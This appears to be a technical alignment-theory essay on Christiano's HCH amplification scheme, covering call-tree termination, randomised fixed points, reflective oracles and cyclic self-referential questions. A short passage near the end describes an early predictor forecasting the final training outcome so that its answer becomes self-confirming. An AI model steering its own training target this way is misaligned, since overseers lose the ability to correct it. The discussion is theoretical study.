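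Ernst Zermelo's 1913 paper on chess has no rules for stopping a game, and Zermelo counts an endless game as a draw. *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory* (Schwalbe and Walker, 1997) translates the paper and describes the work that followed. In 1928/29 László Kalmár characterised a player's winning positions as the smallest set that meets certain conditions. For white in chess, the set must include white's checkmates, every position from which white can move into the set, and every position from which all of black's moves lead into it. These conditions hold with or without P1 through P4, so the smallest set excludes them. The equation J = F(J) doesn't require the smallest solution, so it also allows the false wins.

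Hugh can fix his recursion by using the official rules. Under *Article 9* of the laws of FIDE, the international chess federation, a game is automatically a draw when a position appears for the fifth time, or after 75 moves by each side without a capture or pawn move, unless the last of these moves gives checkmate. A game has at most 96 pawn moves and 30 captures, so the 75-move rule ends every game within 20,000 single moves. A player may also claim a draw earlier, at the third appearance of a position or after 50 such moves by each side, but these rules alone don't guarantee an end, because the players may never claim. To apply the rules, Hugh has to include the history of the game in his questions as well as the board. Kalmár used a similar device, the "script game", in which a position includes all the positions that led to it.

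A counter that falls with each sub-question also makes the tree end. It keeps Zermelo's version of chess, whereas the 75-move rule can turn a very slow win into a draw. Hugh asks whether white can force checkmate within k moves, and each sub-question allows one move fewer. Zermelo argued that a forced win never takes more moves than there are positions in the game, so k can safely be set to that number. If a position came up twice on the way to a win, he reasoned, white could have played the first time as he did the second and won sooner. König objected that black might not play the same way both times, and Kalmár later filled this gap in the proof. Hugh then asks the same question for black, and if neither side can force checkmate, he answers "draw".

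### Does a tree that ends add anything?

Vaniver's reply persuaded Kennaway that the recursion could end, but not that it was useful. Kennaway objected that if Hugh only asks smaller questions and does the rest himself, the machine doesn't help him unless it simulates him faster than he can think. Even then, he gets only "the same answer that unaided Hugh would have got, but faster".

This is nearly right for a Hugh with unlimited time and paper. He could work through the whole call tree himself, pausing his work on each question to answer its sub-questions, as long as he approached each one as freshly as a copy does, without remembering the others. A finite tree takes a finite time, so HCH can't reach an answer that this Hugh couldn't. But the real Hugh has only a few days, and cousin_it's ten-level tree contains about three million years of work, so he couldn't get its answer by working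 alone.

This reply depends on the machine answering at once, and it leaves open whether people can divide hard problems into pieces that take a day each. Christiano thought cousin_it's tree might be able to handle general relativity, at least if the copies could also use pointers, which let them refer to material without copying it into a message. He acknowledged that most people were less optimistic. Cousin_it replied that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus, and asked what the people in the tree would typically do all day. Nobody in the tree needs to have learned calculus for it to end on time and contain three million years of work.

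### No general test for whether a tree ends

*Implementing our considered judgment* includes a strategy for computations too long for one person to carry out. Hugh receives a question that contains the current state of a computation, carries out one step, and asks the machine for the result of continuing from the new state. Christiano restricts this to computations that need at most a gigabyte of memory, because each state has to fit into a question.

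Without that restriction, messages can grow without limit, and Hugh can use the strategy to run any computer program. If the program has halted, he reports the result. Otherwise, he runs one more step and asks another copy to continue. The chain of copies ends if and only if the program halts. A general procedure that decides whether a question's call tree ends would therefore decide whether any program halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs. So there is no general test for call trees either, even if Hugh only follows this instruction.

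With the one-gigabyte limit and a deterministic Hugh, we can in principle test whether the call tree ends by following it until it either ends or repeats a question on the same chain. One of these must happen because there are only finitely many possible questions. If a question repeats, the tree never ends, because the later copy of Hugh does exactly what the earlier one did and so reaches the question again. But there are so many possible questions that the test may take far too long to be useful.

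Turing's result doesn't rule out proofs that particular questions are well-founded, such as the one using the counter. And if a tree with unlimited messages ends, running it for long enough will show this. But no general method can determine whether a tree that is still running will ever stop.

If Hugh behaves randomly, one completed run doesn't prove that the tree always ends, because the next run might go on forever. *On the Hardness of Almost-Sure Termination* (2015) proves that deciding whether a random program ends with probability 1 on a given input is as hard as deciding whether an ordinary program halts on every input. A device that could solve the halting problem still couldn't decide this. Hugh can also run random programs one step at a time, so the same result holds for his call trees when messages have no length limit.

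## HCH as a set of answers consistent with itself

Some questions have call trees that never end, such as a question about a chess position that recurs after four moves. Nobody can answer such a question by working down the tree, but the equation J = F(J), which *Implementing our considered judgment* uses to define considered judgment, may still have a solution.

The equation must hold for all of J's answers at once. Suppose J answers "no" to the headwind question and "7 hours" to the flight question. The flight answer passes, because Hugh writes "7 hours" when told "no", but the headwind answer fails, because Hugh reads the forecast and writes "yes". If J answers "yes" and "7 hours", the headwind answer passes and the flight answer fails. Both answers pass only if J answers "yes" and "8 hours".

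A J that passes everywhere may still be a poor guide. Christiano notes that a four-year-old's considered judgment about political economy would probably be no better than the child's first reaction. He hopes adults are different, because they know to ask how to approach a question and a few days give them time to use the reply.

### A Hugh who contradicts his machine

Suppose Hugh believes his first idea about a certain yes-or-no question is always wrong. He asks the machine the same question and writes the opposite of its answer.

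| J's answer | What Hugh writes after consulting J |
|---|---|
| yes | no |
| no | yes |

Whichever of the two answers J gives, Hugh gives a different one after consulting J. Since J = F(J) has to hold for every question, this one question rules out every deterministic J, even if Hugh's other questions are all as harmless as the one about the headwind.

Now let J answer at random, with a fresh draw at each call, and let p be the probability that it answers "yes". Hugh writes "yes" whenever he hears "no", which happens with probability 1 − p. Consistency requires p = 1 − p, and the only solution is p = 1/2. Hugh still contradicts each reply he gets, but the reply and his own answer are separate draws, and each is "yes" half the time.

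This Hugh follows a fixed rule, so all the randomness in his answers comes from the machine, which in turn imitates a Hugh with a random machine. The regress has no first coin toss. The probability 1/2 is the only self-consistent value, and it doesn't express how confident Hugh is. Christiano expects the same behaviour from his predictor. He writes that if he asks it to predict what it won't predict, "it will just output a uniform distribution".

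### Why a randomised fixed point always exists

The proof behind Christiano's appeal to Brouwer's theorem is short enough to give in full.

Let there be N possible questions and K possible answers. A randomised J is then a table with N rows and K columns, where the entry J(q, a) is the probability that J answers question q with a. No entry is negative, and each row adds up to 1. Let T be the set of all such tables.

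T is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two tables in T is also in T. It is also compact, which in finitely many dimensions means that it is bounded and contains its own boundary. T is bounded because all entries lie between 0 and 1, and it contains its boundary because the limit of any convergent sequence of tables in T is also a table whose rows add up to 1.

F turns each table into another table. The entry F(J)(q, a) is the probability that Hugh writes a when he gets q and J answers his sub-questions. Suppose he makes at most c calls. He might ask s₁ and hear r₁, then ask s₂ and hear r₂, and so on until he writes a. Because every call is a fresh draw, he hears exactly these replies with probability

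J(s₁, r₁) × J(s₂, r₂) × …

with at most c factors. Adding up these products for all the sequences of replies that lead him to write a gives F(J)(q, a). (If Hugh tosses coins, each product also includes the probability of his tosses.) There are only finitely many such sequences, so every entry of F(J) is a polynomial in the entries of J. Polynomials are continuous, and therefore F is too.

By Brouwer's theorem, every continuous function from a non-empty compact convex set in finitely many dimensions to itself has at least one fixed point. Applying this to F and T gives a table J with J = F(J).

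The theorem is easy to picture with one question and two answers. T is then the line from p = 0 to p = 1. The graph of F is an unbroken curve that starts at or above the diagonal and ends at or below it, so it must meet the diagonal. For the contradicting Hugh, the graph is a straight line that falls from 1 to 0 and meets the diagonal at 1/2. Some other curves meet the diagonal several times, so HCH may have several fixed points.

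Social scientists had used this argument long before HCH. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, traces it to two papers from 1954, one by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and one by Herbert Simon. They wanted to know whether a public forecast can be correct once people react to it. They used Brouwer's theorem to show, contrary to earlier arguments, that a correct forecast exists if the reaction is continuous.

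### What the proof depends on

If the machine's reply had to be the very answer Hugh was about to write, rather than a fresh draw, the contradicting Hugh would again have no consistent answer. It also matters whether two calls with the same question are separate draws. Suppose Hugh asks the machine his own question twice and writes "yes" unless both replies are "yes". With separate draws, the probability p of "yes" satisfies p = 1 − p², so p = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.62. If the machine instead stores its first reply and repeats it, Hugh effectively asks once, and p = 1 − p gives 0.5. Ought's remedy for repeated work, saving and reusing replies, can therefore change the answers when J is random.

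Hugh must also get sample answers rather than the probabilities themselves. Suppose the machine reported the number p, and Hugh wrote "yes" if it was below 1/2 and "no" otherwise. If p is below 1/2, he always writes "yes", so p should be 1. If p is 1/2 or more, he always writes "no", so p should be 0. No value of p works, and Brouwer's theorem doesn't apply because F jumps at 1/2. *When wishful thinking works* (AlexMennen, 2018) uses essentially this example for a person trying to form accurate beliefs about a claim that refers to those beliefs. AlexMennen credits the post's main idea to Scott Garrabrant.

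In HCH, Hugh can estimate p, the probability that a reply is "yes", by asking his question 999 times. Suppose he writes "yes" if fewer than 500 of the replies are "yes". His probability of writing "yes" falls very steeply near p = 1/2, but it is still a continuous function of p, and it equals p exactly when p = 1/2.

The number of calls needs a limit too. With unlimited time, Hugh could repeat his question until the machine replies "yes", and then write "no". If p, the probability that the machine replies "yes", is greater than 0, he eventually hears "yes" and writes "no", so p should be 0. But if p is 0, he asks forever and writes nothing. Christiano's Hugh has only a few days, so he can't keep asking forever.

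Finally, there must be only finitely many possible answers. Suppose someone asks Hugh, "What number is one larger than the answer to this question?" He puts the question to the machine, hears a whole number n and writes n + 1. Let P(n) be the probability that J answers n. Hugh never writes 0, so P(0) = 0. He writes 1 only if he hears 0, so P(1) = P(0) = 0. Likewise, P(2), P(3) and all the others are 0. These probabilities must add up to 1 but add up to 0, so no randomised fixed point exists.

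Christiano's limit of one gigabyte per file removes this problem, because there is then a largest number M that fits into a file. The fixed point depends on what Hugh does when the machine replies M:

| Hugh's response to M | Fixed point |
|---|---|
| He writes M again | M with probability 1 |
| He starts again at 0 | Every number from 0 to M is equally likely |

A fixed point still exists with infinitely many questions, as long as there are finitely many answers and each Hugh makes a limited number of calls. T then has infinitely many rows, so the proof uses a version of Brouwer's theorem for infinitely many dimensions.

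Heitzig avoids the need for continuity by letting an oracle report a set of values. A set C is consistent in his sense if it contains exactly the reactions to its subsets, including C itself. Heitzig applies this to sets of probabilities, but it also works for sets of answers. Suppose the contradicting Hugh writes "yes" if the machine returns an empty set, and also if it returns both answers. We start with the empty set, and he reacts with "yes", which gives us {yes}. The subsets of {yes} are the empty set and {yes} itself, and he reacts to them with "yes" and "no", which gives us {yes, no}. His reactions to the subsets of {yes, no} are also "yes" and "no", so this set is consistent.

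The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that a smallest consistent set exists, because a larger set has more subsets and so can't produce fewer reactions. This gives an oracle a fixed rule to follow when several answers are consistent, which is Heitzig's main aim. For the contradicting Hugh, the set shows only that either answer is possible, while the randomised fixed point also gives their probabilities.

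### Finding the best answer by asking again

A fixed point can produce an answer that every finite tree is likely to miss. In Christiano's example, Hugh is asked for the best X, such as the best plan for getting to the moon, and settles on his best guess. He then asks the machine the same question and adopts its reply if it is better than his guess.

Let e be the probability that Hugh finds the best X without help, and p the probability that the machine returns it. If Hugh recognises the best X when he sees it, he gives the right answer unless both he and the machine miss it:

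p = 1 − (1 − e)(1 − p)

This simplifies to e(1 − p) = 0, so if e is greater than 0, p must be 1. Even if Hugh finds the best plan only once in a thousand attempts, the only consistent machine returns it every time. In a cut-off tree, HCH_n succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − e)^(n+1), which for e = 1/1,000 is only about 63% at depth 1,000.

All this relies on Hugh comparing answers correctly. Christiano calls the approach dangerous and warns that a brute-force search may find something very persuasive but wrong.

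### Reflective oracles

HCH's machine imitates only one person, whereas a reflective oracle answers questions about any program, including programs that can consult the oracle. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) introduced the idea to give game theory a foundation in which players are an ordinary part of the world. If two players each tried to predict the other by running the other's program, they would never finish. They can avoid this regress by asking an oracle instead.

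A query consists of a program M and a threshold p, and asks whether M returns 1 with probability greater than p. If M always finishes and returns 0 or 1, the rules are:

- If M returns 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle answers 1.
- If the probability is less than p, it answers 0.
- If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random, with any odds.

Each call to the oracle is an independent draw, even if the query is the same. In the paper's example, a liar program asks the oracle whether the program will return 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then returns the opposite of the oracle's answer. Let x be the probability that the oracle answers 1, so the program returns 1 with probability 1 − x. If 1 − x were more than 1/2, the oracle would have to answer 1 every time, making x = 1 and 1 − x = 0, a contradiction. If 1 − x were less than 1/2, the oracle would have to answer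 0 every time, making x = 0 and 1 − x = 1, also a contradiction. That leaves x = 1/2, where the oracle may randomise.

Brouwer's theorem isn't enough to prove that such oracles exist, because the rules jump from 0 to 1 at the threshold. Kakutani's theorem covers functions that assign a set of values to each point. If every set is non-empty and convex, and the graph contains its own boundary, then some point belongs to its own set. For the liar program, the permitted values are 1 if x is less than 1/2, 0 if x is greater, and everything from 0 to 1 if x is exactly 1/2, so 1/2 is one of its own permitted values. AlexMennen repairs the example with reported probabilities in the same way, although the result there is only almost a fixed point.

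For the general proof, Fallenstein and colleagues use an infinite table that records the oracle's probability of answering 1 to each query, and each program's probability of returning 1 from every state it can be in. These entries have to agree from one step to the next. For example, if a program in state A flips a fair coin to decide between states B and C, the entry for A must be the average of the entries for B and C. An oracle call counts as a coin flip whose odds come from the table. Because there are infinitely many programs, the proof uses a version of Kakutani's theorem for infinitely many dimensions, which Ky Fan published in 1952.

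The proof also covers programs that may never finish. If M is such a program, the oracle acts as if M returned 1 with some probability q. This q must be at least the probability that M returns 1 and at most 1 minus the probability that it returns 0. For the Hugh who asks until he hears "yes" and then writes "no", the only value that fits is q = 0. The machine answers "no" on his behalf every time, so he keeps asking and never writes anything.

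### HCH with a reflective oracle

A program can use a reflective oracle to do what HCH's machine does. Let q be the probability that Hugh answers "yes" to some question. The program queries the oracle on whether q is greater than 1/2, then on whether it is greater than 1/4 or 3/4, depending on the result, and continues this way, halving the range in which q must lie with each query. It also picks a random number u between 0 and 1. As soon as the range lies entirely above or below u, the program stops and outputs "yes" if q is above u and "no" if it is below. The output is therefore "yes" with probability q, just as if Hugh had answered. The program can build longer answers bit by bit.

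Suppose a program simulates Hugh and, whenever he asks a question, answers it by applying this method to the program itself. The program's answers form a randomised fixed point of HCH. In *Forum Digest*, jessicata (2015) mentions a proposal of this kind that predates the name HCH. It is a method of Christiano's for automating philosophy, written up by Nisan Stiennon, in which a person recursively asks himself questions through a reflective oracle and gets immediate answers.

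A reflective oracle is much more powerful than HCH needs, since any Hugh who can call one can learn the output of any program that finishes, however long it runs. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) show that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which means that an ordinary program can print a series of estimates that approaches the right value, but nobody can tell how close the current estimate is. They also extend the existence proof from two possible outputs to any finite number.

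The paper uses reflective oracles for players who must form beliefs about one another. It describes the assumption that all the players use the same oracle as hard to justify. In HCH the assumption holds by definition, because all the copies consult the same J. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) builds on the same construction for agents that predict their own actions as well as everyone else's.

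Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, studies a predictor that resembles the one Christiano assumes. Solomonoff induction is an idealised way to predict a sequence of bits. It combines the predictions of a vast class of hypotheses, giving more weight to those with short descriptions. The ordinary version can't be computed with the resources available to its hypotheses. With a reflective oracle, the predictor is one of its own hypotheses, so a hypothesis can also refer to the predictor's forecasts.

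This applies directly to Christiano's log of questions and answers. Assume that a program K bits long can work out the probabilities of Hugh's answers from the question and the predictor's forecasts. Consider a rival predictor that uses this program whenever an answer comes next in the log and copies the original predictor's forecast whenever a question comes next. Kusum measures errors by log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that a predictor gave to what actually happened. By Kusum's bound, the original predictor's total loss exceeds the rival's by at most

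(K + C) ln 2

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on Hugh or on the length of the log. As the log grows, the average excess per answer therefore falls to zero or below. Averaged over the log, the predictor forecasts Hugh's answers about as well as someone who knew exactly how he uses the forecasts, without needing any theory of where the questions come from.

However, a predictor can have a low average error and still make large errors on the questions that matter. Christiano points out that if the training questions are random files, nearly all of them are meaningless, so a predictor could be right 99.999% of the time and wrong about every sensible question. He therefore has the predictor generate its own training questions to resemble the ones it actually receives.

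### Limits on time and on the call tree

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed modelling HCH with a bounded reflective oracle. One bound limits how long each program may run, as Hugh's few days do. The other limits the size of the tree of calls a program can set off, like a call budget. Demski treats HCH and the bounded oracle as interchangeable. HCH is a program that simulates a human who only calls simulations of himself, and the humans in HCH can carry out any program's steps by hand, asking a copy whenever the program calls the oracle.

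Demski also compares HCH with logical induction, a method for improving probability estimates by treating them as prices in a market whose traders are strategies for answering questions. Over time the market gives more weight to the more reliable traders, whereas HCH always uses the same person at the same moment. In Demski's version, the market consults the traders, and the traders can consult the market. In a comment, Christiano asked how a trader can consult the market if an oracle can answer questions only about programs with smaller oracles. He added that he rarely thinks about HCH with a limited tree and usually has in mind versions like HCH^P, in which the human consults a predictor.

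Christiano's question shows that the two bounds affect circularity differently. If only each program's running time is limited, two programs can still consult each other, so their answers have to be consistent. If every call must also leave fewer resources for the calls below it, no program can consult itself with the same resources, which removes the circularity.

Another construction, the resource-limited reflective oracle, makes the difference explicit. Every query includes a number n, which determines how long the program it asks about may run. Even if this time is limited to a polynomial in n, such as n², the oracle can report the result of any computation that ends. Suppose a program simulates some other program A for n steps. If A finishes, the program reports the result, and otherwise it asks the oracle about itself with 2^n in place of n. Starting from n = 10, the next call gets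 1,024 and the one after that gets a number with 309 digits. Each of these numbers is short enough to write down within the time allowed. If A ever finishes, some call in the chain runs long enough to reach its result.

Forbidding n from growing from one call to the next fixes this. Only finitely many different queries are then possible below any starting point, but they can still form a loop. For example, the contradicting Hugh can pass on his question with the same n, and 1/2 is again the only consistent probability. If n must fall with each call, no loop is possible.

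| Rule for n | Consequence |
|---|---|
| It may grow | A chain of calls can simulate any program for as long as it runs |
| It may stay the same or fall | Calls can go round in circles, so the answers come from a fixed point |
| It must fall | Every chain ends, and there is only one result |

Christiano's original HCH belongs in the middle row, because every copy gets the same few days and the same one-gigabyte files. A tree with a call budget belongs in the bottom row.

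The resource-limited construction's theorems took about two hours, and their author called the work "super-preliminary". According to a remark published with it, the existence proof isn't rigorous and repairing it should probably come first, though the remark's writer expected the proof to go through.

Fallenstein and colleagues close this gap when every query has the same time limit. They prove that a suitable oracle exists for any finite set of queries whose programs make a limited number of calls, all to queries in that set. For k queries and at most B calls per program, they construct a game with k(2B + 1) players and take the oracle's probabilities from a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. The game for the liar program has three players. One represents the oracle's answer to the query, another supplies an independent draw with the same odds, and the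 third has payoffs that force those odds to match.

To meet the theorem's conditions, we stop every program when its time runs out and have it return 0. A program with limited time can write only finitely many queries and make only a limited number of calls, so an oracle exists for all such programs. The oracle is accurate about every program that would have finished in time. If the time limit depends on n, we can fix the oracle's answers for the smallest n first and then work upwards, because a program with a given n can query the oracle only about that n or smaller ones.

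## Cycles and self-referential questions: how many solutions, and does the depth limit choose one?

Someone asks Hugh whether malaria vaccines deserve more money. He thinks they do if anti-malarial drugs do, so he asks his machine about the drugs. The copy of Hugh who gets that question thinks the drugs deserve more money if the vaccines do, so he asks about the vaccines. The call tree is an endless chain in which the two questions alternate and nobody examines malaria itself.

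Loops like this can give HCH several solutions, as Christiano conceded to cousin_it, who had also asked whether a practical approximation would lead to the right one. Christiano replied that ruling out a bad solution takes work, and that he "wouldn't count on a method magically finding the answer".

The most obvious method is to take HCH_n for a large n. Four small examples show how it behaves when the tree has no natural end. In each, p_n is the probability that HCH_n answers "yes". The value of p_0 depends on the bottom answers, which may come from Hugh working alone or from a default.

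### Two questions that defer to each other

Let v and d be the probabilities that J answers "yes" about vaccines and about drugs. Hugh copies the machine's reply both times, so consistency requires v = d and d = v. These are the same equation, so any shared value satisfies it. For example, J may answer "yes" to both questions, "no" to both, or give each a 37% chance of "yes".

Now cut the tree off. Suppose that Hugh, working alone, would say "yes" to vaccines and "no" to drugs:

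| Depth | More money for vaccines? | More money for drugs? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | no |
| 1 | no | yes |
| 2 | yes | no |
| 3 | no | yes |

The two answers swap at every level, so they don't converge as the depth increases, even though there are infinitely many fixed points. If Hugh alone would give the same answer to both questions, that answer stays the same at every depth, so the limit exists but is just the answer he would give without consulting anyone.

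Longer loops behave the same way. In the chess example with positions P1 to P4, each position has the same value as the next one in the loop. If the copies recognise the losing moves as losing, HCH_5's verdict on P1 is the guess that the Hugh at the lowest level makes about P2, and HCH_6's verdict is his guess about P3. Adding levels changes which position he guesses about, but gives him no more information about the game.

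Reflective oracles don't remove this freedom. If two programs each simulate the other, neither ever returns anything, so the oracle may treat them as returning 1 with any probability from 0 to 1. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that for every Nash equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle makes the players play it. For example, if two drivers care only about keeping to the same side of the road, there is an oracle for each of the three equilibria: both keep left, both keep right, or each tosses a fair coin.

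### The contrary answer

The contradicting Hugh, who asks the machine his own question and writes the opposite of its reply, has exactly one randomised fixed point, with p = 1/2. His cut-off trees follow the rule

p_(n+1) = 1 − p_n

If he says "yes" when he works alone, HCH_100 always answers "yes" and HCH_101 always answers "no". If he says "yes" 60% of the time, the probability of "yes" alternates between 0.6 and 0.4 as the depth increases. Unlike the vaccine question, which has more than one solution, this question has only one, 1/2, and the sequence converges only if p_0 = 1/2.

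*Closed Timelike Curves Make Quantum and Classical Computing Equivalent* (Aaronson and Watrous, 2008) describes the same solution for a time traveller who kills his own grandfather. He is born with probability 1/2, so he prevents his own birth with probability 1/2, which is consistent with his being born with probability 1/2.

Copying and contradiction can also occur in the same loop. In Matching Pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and the first player wins if the coins match. If each could predict the other, the first would copy the second's choice and the second would choose the opposite of the first's. If both start with heads and each responds to the other's previous choice, the pairs are heads–heads, heads–tails, tails–tails and tails–heads, and then they repeat.

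In a loop where each question either copies or contradicts the next, the solutions depend on whether the number of contradictions is even or odd. If one question is answered "yes" with probability p, going once round the loop turns p back into p when the number is even, and into 1 − p when it is odd. An even number therefore leaves one solution for each p from 0 to 1. An odd number requires p = 1 − p, so the only solution is the one in which every answer is "yes" half the time.

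If Hugh is less stubborn, p_n can converge as the depth n grows. Suppose he contradicts the machine 90% of the time and otherwise copies it. Then p_(n+1) = 0.9 − 0.8p_n, and starting from p_0 = 1 gives 0.1, 0.82, 0.244 and 0.705. Each level moves p to the other side of 1/2 but a fifth closer to it, so the sequence approaches the fixed point 1/2.

### A vote among three copies

Asked whether a poem is good, Hugh puts the same question to the machine three times and goes with the majority. He writes "yes" if all three replies are "yes", which has probability p³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3p²(1 − p). Adding these gives

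p_(n+1) = 3p_n² − 2p_n³

A fixed point satisfies p = 3p² − 2p³, which is the same as p(2p − 1)(p − 1) = 0. The solutions are 0, 1/2 and 1.

| Depth | Starting at 0.6 | Starting at 0.5 | Starting at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.5 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.648 | 0.5 | 0.352 |
| 2 | 0.716 | 0.5 | 0.284 |
| 3 | 0.803 | 0.5 | 0.197 |
| 4 | 0.899 | 0.5 | 0.101 |
| 5 | 0.972 | 0.5 | 0.028 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.5 | 0.002 |

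This time a depth limit exists for every p_0, but its value depends on p_0. The limit is 1 if p_0 is above 1/2, 0 if it is below, and 1/2 if it is exactly 1/2. Close to 1/2, each level multiplies the distance from 1/2 by about 1.5, so a slight leaning soon becomes a near-certainty. A Hugh who likes the poem 51% of the time when he works alone says "yes" 92% of the time at depth 10 and 99.9% of the time at depth 12, where the tree has 531,441 Hughs at the bottom.

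If the lowest Hughs instead have a machine that always replies "no", every vote above them is unanimous and the limit is 0. So Hugh approves of the same poem in one version of HCH and rejects it in the other.

The query to a reflective oracle in the liar example works like a vote with an unlimited number of voters. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself will return 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and returns the answer unchanged. If the probability is above 1/2, the oracle must always answer 1, so the probability is 1. If it is below 1/2, the oracle must always answer 0, so the probability is 0. If it is exactly 1/2, the oracle may toss a fair coin, which keeps it at 1/2. Hugh's vote has the same three solutions, but if Hugh copies a single reply, any p is a solution.

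In a trained system, the first model supplies p_0. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which discusses how to safely use AI systems that predict text, agrees that amplification should have only one fixed point in the limit if every sub-question is a strict reduction of the original. But humans may not always break questions down this way, and training stops at a finite depth. The fixed point that training reaches then seems to depend on how the early predictors make their predictions.

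An early predictor might predict the result of the whole training process instead of what Hugh would say at its own stage. If it predicts that the process will end in "yes" for the poem, it answers "yes", Hugh receives three "yes" replies, and his own answer confirms the prediction, as does every later round. A prediction of "no" would be confirmed in the same way. *Conditioning Predictive Models* adds that aiming only at accuracy favors stable fixed points. In the vote, a predictor can be right every time at 0 or 1, but only half the time at 1/2.

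These examples qualify Hubinger's statement that repeated training leads to "the" fixed point. The vaccine question and the vote each have more than one fixed point. The contradicting Hugh has only one, but repeated training leads to it only if the first model already answers "yes" half the time.

Combining the vote with contradiction produces flipping that persists under small changes. If Hugh asks three times and writes the opposite of the majority answer, the only fixed point is again 1/2. Starting from 0.6, the sequence is 0.352, 0.716, 0.197, 0.899, and the swings keep widening until HCH_n almost always answers "yes" at even depths and almost never at odd ones. Starting close to 1/2 only delays this.

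### A search that settles without ending

Suppose someone asks Hugh which of the numbers 2, 3 and 4 divides 15, and he asks the machine the same question. If its reply isn't on the list, he writes 2. If the reply is on the list and divides 15, he keeps it. Otherwise he writes the next number on the list, returning to 2 after 4. So he writes 3 if the reply is 2 or 3, and 2 if the reply is 4.

Every copy asks before he checks anything, so the call tree is an endless chain. But the cut-off trees agree almost at once:

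| Bottom answer | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| "I don't know" | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The fixed point is unique too. Hugh never writes 4 or an answer that isn't on the list, so those answers have probability 0. He writes 2 only after receiving one of them, so 2 also has probability 0, and J answers 3 with probability 1. A finite tree guarantees that the limit and the fixed point agree, but they can also agree when the tree is infinite, as they do here.

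The result depends on the list. None of 2, 4 and 7 divides 15, so with that list the answers cycle as the depth grows, and the only fixed point gives each number probability 1/3. The list 2, 3, 4 and 5 contains two divisors of 15. An answer of 2 at the bottom of the tree leads to 3, and an answer of 4 leads to 5. Any random mixture of 3 and 5 is also a fixed point.

Christiano's method for finding the best X in *Implementing our considered judgment* is also a search of this kind, except that Hugh makes a fresh guess at each level instead of going down a list. If he has no chance of guessing the best X, his equation becomes p = p, and he is copying again.

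In Eliezer Yudkowsky's novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Harry tries to use a time machine to find the two prime factors of 181,429. He expects a note from his future self. If the note is blank, he will write "101 x 101" on a note of his own. If it contains two numbers with the right product, he will copy them. Otherwise he will write the next pair, working through the odd numbers up to 997. He will then take his own note back in time, where it becomes the note he found. Harry concludes that the loop is stable only if the note contains the factors. But the note reads "DO NOT MESS WITH TIME", and Harry, shaken, copies the warning and sends it back in time.

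The warning is a consistent solution, just as the factors 397 and 457 are. Harry had worked out the fixed points of the rule he planned to follow, but the loop's solutions depend on how he would actually respond to any note he might receive. The same is true of HCH, because H(q, J) includes Hugh's reactions to replies he never planned for.

A deep enough cut-off tree with a blank note at the bottom would have given Harry the factors he wanted. If he follows his plan whenever he sees a blank note or two numbers, the answers go through the pairs in order, reach 397 x 457 at depth 66,631 and stay there. The warning never appears, because no copy receives anything that would make him write it. Here the depth limit excludes a fixed point that consistency allows, but only because the bottom answer was a blank note.

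### How much a loop can compute

Aaronson and Watrous studied what computers could do with closed timelike curves, which are paths through spacetime that return to their own past. Nobody knows whether any exist. They used a condition David Deutsch proposed in 1991, that whatever enters the loop must have the same probability distribution as whatever leaves it. For an ordinary computer, this is the equation for a Hugh who asks the machine his own question once, with the machine's reply entering the loop and his answer leaving it.

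The first example is the divisor search with more candidates. A machine receives a whole number below 2^n, keeps it if it solves a given problem, and otherwise adds 1, returning to 0 after the last number. If a solution exists, every consistent loop carries a solution. For n = 100 there are about 10^30 candidates, but the machine checks only one.

Aaronson and Watrous prove that short computations with such loops, whether classical or quantum, can solve exactly the problems in the class PSPACE. These are the problems that an ordinary computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the input, even if it needs exponential time.

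The proof that loops are this powerful uses a loop to run a long computation one step at a time. The loop carries the computation's current state and one extra bit for the verdict. On each pass, the machine advances the state by one step and leaves the bit unchanged. When the computation finishes, the machine sets the bit to "accept" or "reject" and starts again from the beginning. If the computation has a thousand states, the only consistent distribution gives each of them a probability of 1/1,000, and the bit always holds the correct verdict.

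Hugh could follow the same instructions. HCH_n's full answer would then not converge as n grows, because the state advances at every level, but its verdict would eventually stop changing. If the lowest Hugh supplies a state that the real computation never reaches, the first verdict may be wrong, but a clock inside the computation forces even that run to end, and the next run starts from the true beginning and corrects the verdict. So HCH can have a definite answer to the part of the question that matters even if the rest keeps changing.

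The same is true when there are several fixed points. Aaronson and Watrous count a problem as solved only if every consistent distribution gives the same answer, but the distribution needn't be unique. In the search among 2, 3, 4 and 5, consistency guarantees that Hugh returns a divisor, but doesn't determine which one. That is enough to answer whether the list contains a divisor.

The proof in the other direction effectively uses a cut-off tree. To find a state that belongs to a cycle, an ordinary computer can start from any state and apply the rule as many times as there are possible states. The resulting state must be on a cycle, and the computer only has to store the current state and a counter along the way. For Hugh, the tree would have as many levels as there are possible one-gigabyte files.

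### Why deterministic answers end in a cycle

The argument also works when there are many questions and Hugh makes several calls. If neither Hugh nor the bottom answers are random, each HCH_n is a table with one answer for each question. With N questions and K possible answers, there are K^N possible tables, so at least two of the first K^N + 1 levels must have the same table. Each table determines the next, so the tables repeat in a cycle from the first of these two levels onward.

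If the cycle has length one, the table is a fixed point and every question has a depth limit. In a longer cycle, at least one answer keeps changing, though others may have settled. The search for a divisor of 15 ends in a cycle of length one, the vaccine and drug answers can alternate with period two, and Matching Pennies has period four. K^N is too large to give a useful estimate of when the cycle begins.

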